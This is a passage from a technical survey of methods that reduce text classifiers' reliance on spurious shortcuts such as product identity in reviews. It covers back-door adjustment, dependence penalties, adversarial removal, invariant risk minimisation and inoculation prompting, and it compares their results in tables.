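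A 2023 study of hospital notes by Ding and colleagues shows when adjustment reduces accuracy. In the training data, 50% of the notes from one hospital system were positive, meaning they mentioned drug abuse, compared with 20% from a second source. The study measured AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive notes a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. When positive notes became more common in the second source at test time, adjustment raised AUPRC by up to 0.04 with word inputs and up to 0.06 with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a pretrained language model. When the difference between the sources widened instead, adjustment lowered AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02.

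This asymmetry is to be expected, although Ding and colleagues treat it as an open question about where the method applies. If the difference widens, the source predicts the label even better than it did in training, so a classifier that ignores the source loses useful information. Likewise, adjusting for product identity will lower accuracy if a popular film becomes even more popular.

The embeddings gave the best scores when the training and test data matched, but they were more sensitive to a change in the link, even after adjustment. This may be because every number in an embedding mixes content with clues to the source, whereas a word such as "makeup" has its own weight, which training can shrink. The language model that produced the embeddings was kept fixed, so the result does not show how adjustment would work when a whole model is fine-tuned.

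### Errors in the nuisance labels

Back-door adjustment depends on correct nuisance labels. Landeiro and Culotta (2017) deliberately mislabelled the gender of some Twitter users. With correct labels, adjustment raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the link with gender had weakened. As labelling errors increased, this gain shrank and the classifier became less robust. The standard deviation of F1 across different shifts rose from 0.028 with no errors to 0.052 with 10% errors and 0.062 with 20%.

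If the nuisance has two equally common values, random errors in recording them at a rate e multiply the correlation between nuisance and label by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20% therefore reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.48. The classifier then underestimates the nuisance's contribution and leaves some of it in the word weights.

Sometimes the analyst has to infer the nuisance, for example by guessing which phone a forum post is about. Landeiro and Culotta trained a separate classifier to guess gender and used its known error rate to estimate the true correlation between gender and city. They changed some of the guesses until the correlation between guessed gender and city matched the estimate. This raised F1 on the main task by 10 to 15 points at the largest shifts, nearly as much as correct gender labels did. The gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.78. Discarding its least certain guesses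 instead helped very little.

The correction depends on accurate gender predictions. When the gender classifier's F1 was 0.56, matching the correlation made the results less stable than leaving the errors alone. The method also lowered F1 more on a harder task, recognising smokers from their tweets. The loss was about five points when the link between smoking and gender had not changed, even with correct gender labels.

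### Penalising dependence on the product

Neural networks allow a more direct approach, which adds a term to the loss that grows when predictions depend on the nuisance:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × dependence penalty

Veitch and colleagues define two such penalties. Let D measure the distance between two distributions of predictions. For a nuisance with two values, 0 and 1:

- marginal penalty = D(predictions when Z = 0, predictions when Z = 1)
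- conditional penalty = the same distance among truly negative reviews, plus the same distance among truly positive ones

D is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar predictions are within each group with how similar they are between the groups. It is zero when the two groups' predictions have the same distribution. The program estimates it for each batch of training examples.

The conditional penalty suits star ratings, and the marginal one suits helpfulness votes if a common cause links nuisance and label.

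Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews in three experiments. They first added an artificial cue by attaching one of two endings to common words such as "the", with one ending more frequent in positive reviews. After training, they swapped the endings and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. The lowest rate was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. Marginal penalties strong enough to remove the dependence also made ordinary accuracy very low.

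The second experiment used the helpfulness and clothing-tag tasks described earlier, in which the nuisance is whether the review is favourable. The researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured the change in the predicted probability. The penalty that matched the causal direction reduced this change in both tasks. On the clothing task, where the product type influences the text, BERT was more sensitive to the adjectives with the marginal penalty than without it, so a mismatched penalty can strengthen the dependence it is meant to remove.

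The third experiment tested the same tasks on data where the link weakened and then reversed. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty kept much more of their accuracy than BERT with standard training, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The same pattern appeared on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task, where words such as "not" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The conditional penalty considerably improved accuracy on the worst group, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. But when λ was too high, BERT gave the same answer to every example, which satisfies either penalty perfectly. The analyst should therefore check both accuracy and dependence when choosing λ.

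### Removing the product with an adversary

Adversarial removal enforces independence with a second network, the adversary, which tries to recover the nuisance from the classifier's internal representation. Training has two goals:

- adjust the adversary to minimise its own loss at predicting the product
- adjust the classifier to minimise (sentiment loss − λ × adversary's loss)

The classifier's loss falls when the adversary makes more mistakes, so training removes the information the adversary was using from the representation. Veitch and colleagues mention such methods as another way to enforce their conditions. For star ratings, the adversary should also receive the true label, or the analyst should balance the labels within each product. Otherwise, on biased data, the adversary can use sentiment to help predict the product, and training will remove sentiment along with product information.

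Even when the adversary performs at chance level, a new probe may still recover the information, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with tweets.

The method is even harder to use when there are many products. An adversary that must predict which of 50 products a review is about is as insensitive to the shortcut as a probe with the same task, so it provides only a weak signal for removing the shortcut.

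The adversary also has to learn to recognise every product, including those with few reviews. Dependence penalties have a similar difficulty. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples. With 50 products at β = 0.9, a batch of that size contains about 20 reviews per product, and only two of these conflict with the product's favoured label, which is too few to give a useful estimate of a distribution.

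One solution is to replace the product ID with the product's favoured label in training. The nuisance then has two values, and each batch contains about 100 conflicting reviews. The adversary has to recover exactly the information the shortcut uses. This would not remove differences between products that favour the same label, and it has not yet been tested on reviews.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) also needs nuisance labels. It minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. Fifty products with two sentiment labels make 100 groups, so grouping products by their favoured label would help here too.

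### Several sources and no product IDs

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, doesn't need to know the nuisance. It needs training data from at least two sources, called environments, in which the misleading link differs in strength while the useful one stays the same. For reviews, the sources might be two shops, two countries or two periods. The method looks for a classifier that no single source could improve by rescaling its scores. In the version that Grunenwald and colleagues tested, training minimises

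Σ over sources e of [ Rₑ + λ × (slope of Rₑ)² ]

Rₑ is the average loss in source e. The slope is the rate at which this loss would change if all the classifier's scores were multiplied by a number slightly above 1.

Suppose a name agrees with the label in 90% of one shop's reviews and 70% of another's. Standard training on the pooled data fits the average, 80%, by giving the name a log-odds weight of ln 4, or 1.39. The slope is 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.14 in the first shop, where a larger weight would fit better, and +0.14 in the second, where a smaller weight would. With λ = 100, the squared slopes add 3.8 to the total loss. Dropping the name raises the prediction loss by only 0.39, so the best weight is close to zero. An opinion word that agrees with the label 75% of the time in both shops has a slope of zero and keeps its weight.

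If the name agreed with the label 80% of the time in both shops, it would keep its weight too. The name of a film that is equally popular everywhere therefore looks like a reliable sign of sentiment. Grunenwald and colleagues found that even a small difference between sources was often enough for IRM to help, and that larger differences tended to bring more benefit.

#### Results with reversed shortcuts

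They tested three ways in which a shortcut can arise on three datasets: Amazon book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In all nine combinations, IRM was more accurate than standard training when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate. These are the accuracies for book reviews, where the task was to predict helpfulness:

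| Origin of the shortcut | Data like training: standard | Data like training: IRM | Reversed: standard | Reversed: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label produced the cue | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Selection | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

IRM also helped when gender was the nuisance in the biographies, raising average accuracy on reversed data from 43% to 79% across the ten pairs of professions. The gain was 44 points for pairs with similar biographies and 27 points for pairs with dissimilar ones, where standard training had relied less on gender. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8% to 47%, which is still below chance.

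The choice of λ is a weak point. Grunenwald and colleagues used 1,000 for the biographies but otherwise chose 100 by comparing accuracy on reversed data, which a practitioner may not have. In that comparison, standard training was more accurate than all four penalised versions in all 12 settings with a common cause. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, where IRM did better in all three common-cause cases, so the evidence for IRM is stronger under the other two mechanisms.

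#### Actors' names

The experiment with Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler is the closest to product names. In one training source the actor's name always agreed with the sentiment of the review, and in the other it agreed 85% of the time. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others, for a test in which every review contains one of the names:

| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM, λ = 100 |
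|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name conflicts with the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Balanced | 72.2% | 69.9% |
| GTB at β = 0.9 | 86% | 97% |

IRM reduced the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflicting reviews from 29.6 points to 5.5 and raised GTB by 11 points. But balanced accuracy fell, because IRM lost more accuracy on agreeing reviews than it gained on conflicting ones. Choosing between these classifiers by GTB alone would therefore mean picking the one that makes more mistakes on balanced data. IRM would be the more accurate method only if fewer than about 40% of the names agreed with the label.

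A weaker penalty, λ = 10, avoided this loss but brought smaller improvements. Accuracy over the unaltered, agreeing and conflicting reviews together was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for standard training. Adding a conflicting name lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for standard training. No value of λ worked well for both names. At λ = 75, naming the "negative" actor no longer affected accuracy on positive reviews, but naming the "positive" actor still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 12.4 points.

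The penalty was more worthwhile when names were more common. With names in 25% of the training reviews and λ = 50, the drop caused by a conflicting name shrank from 29.1 to 11.5 points, and accuracy over the three kinds of review rose by about one point. Since most reviews contain some clue to the product, the benefit for product identity might also be larger than in the main experiment.

#### Conditions for using it

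Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear layer. A large network that is fine-tuned in full may satisfy the penalty on its training data but still rely on the shortcut on other data.

The researchers also built their sources so that the shortcut differed between them. In earlier work they review, IRM had no consistent advantage on naturally occurring sources, including in the WILDS tests, but did better on sources built around a known bias. Splitting reviews by shop may therefore achieve little unless the products' reputations differ between shops.

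For star ratings, the share of positive reviews should also be the same in every source, because the best prediction for an ambiguous review depends on that share. Resampling each source to the same share achieves this without product IDs.

### Neither product IDs nor several sources

Without either, an analyst can look for conflicting reviews among a classifier's mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Grunenwald and colleagues describe as an alternative, trains an ordinary classifier, gives more weight to the examples it misclassified, and trains again. Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased model to find conflicting examples. It assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task. Related methods start from a known superficial rule and change the weights of the examples that fit it.

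If a classifier relies on "Skywalker", many of its mistakes will be negative reviews of Star Wars films. But its mistakes will also include reviews that are sarcastic, vague or labelled with the wrong star rating. A method that gives all these mistakes more weight could make the classifier worse. Grunenwald and colleagues did not include any of these methods in their experiments.

### Describing the shortcut to a language model

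Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can learn to rely less on a shortcut if each training example includes an instruction to use it. They call this inoculation prompting. The instruction is absent when people use the model.

The idea resembles back-door adjustment. During training, something other than the review text accounts for the misleading link, so the model has less reason to learn it from the text. Wichers and colleagues propose a rough formula for how much of an unwanted tendency fine-tuning adds when the instruction is absent:

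k × (tendency in the training data − tendency that the instruction already produces before training)

The factor k is close to 1 if what the model learns with the instruction carries over fully to prompts without it. Suppose the link in the training data corresponds to a gap of 30 points between agreeing and conflicting reviews, and the instruction alone produces a gap of 25. With k = 0.8, fine-tuning with the instruction adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Fine-tuning without it would add 30.

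They tested this with Llama 3 8B on the restaurant reviews described earlier. Mentions of ambiance went with high ratings in the training data, and they reversed this link in the test data. One instruction read: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading link. Even the worst of the instructions compared did much better than training normally and adding a warning at test time. The instruction had to name the right shortcut, since versions about food or shoe size did much worse. Results were averages over at least ten training runs, but the paper gives the accuracies only in charts.

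An analyst can compare instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one makes the untrained model use the shortcut. In this experiment, that measure correlated at 0.90 with how well the instruction worked. Training with the instruction on data without the misleading link caused no significant loss of accuracy. However, a model trained with the instruction relied more on ambiance when prompted to, so the method does not erase the association.

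The method also worked in a second experiment, where the misleading topic was food and the reviews had no added lists of topics. Product identity would be harder to describe in an instruction. The instruction could mention that reviews of Star Wars films are more positive than others, but 50 products would need 50 such statements or a general one about popular products. The analyst also has to know the shortcut in advance, although an automatic search such as UNMASK could suggest candidates. In two other experiments, on code and on toxic replies, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training.

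### Choosing a method

None of these experiments used individual products as the nuisance. Most review datasets include product IDs, so balancing and back-door adjustment are the natural methods to try first. Balancing is suitable only if every product has enough reviews of both labels. The analyst should compare any method with standard training, using balanced accuracy and separate results for agreeing and conflicting reviews.

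| Method | What it needs | Result when the link changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Product IDs, and both labels for each product | As good as strong adjustment on Twitter, but ten points below the other methods on IMDb | Discards 80% of the reviews at β = 0.9 |
| Back-door adjustment | Accurate product IDs | Accuracy up from 60% to 81% on Twitter | About two points on Twitter, five on a harder task |
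| Dependence penalty | Product IDs and the causal direction | Much smaller losses on Amazon reviews | Somewhat lower ordinary accuracy; the wrong penalty can increase dependence |
| Adversarial removal | Product IDs, preferably with few distinct values | Unknown for products; a new probe may still find the nuisance | Can remove sentiment too if the data are biased |
| IRM | Sources with different links but equal label shares | 6.9 to 58.1 points higher on reversed data | 2.2 to 11.7 points; lower balanced accuracy with actors' names |
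| More weight on mistakes | Mistakes that are mostly conflicting reviews | Unknown for products | May emphasise vague or mislabelled reviews |
| Inoculation prompting | A language model to fine-tune and a description of the shortcut | Recovered most of the lost accuracy on restaurant reviews | No significant loss on clean data; the model follows the shortcut more readily on request |
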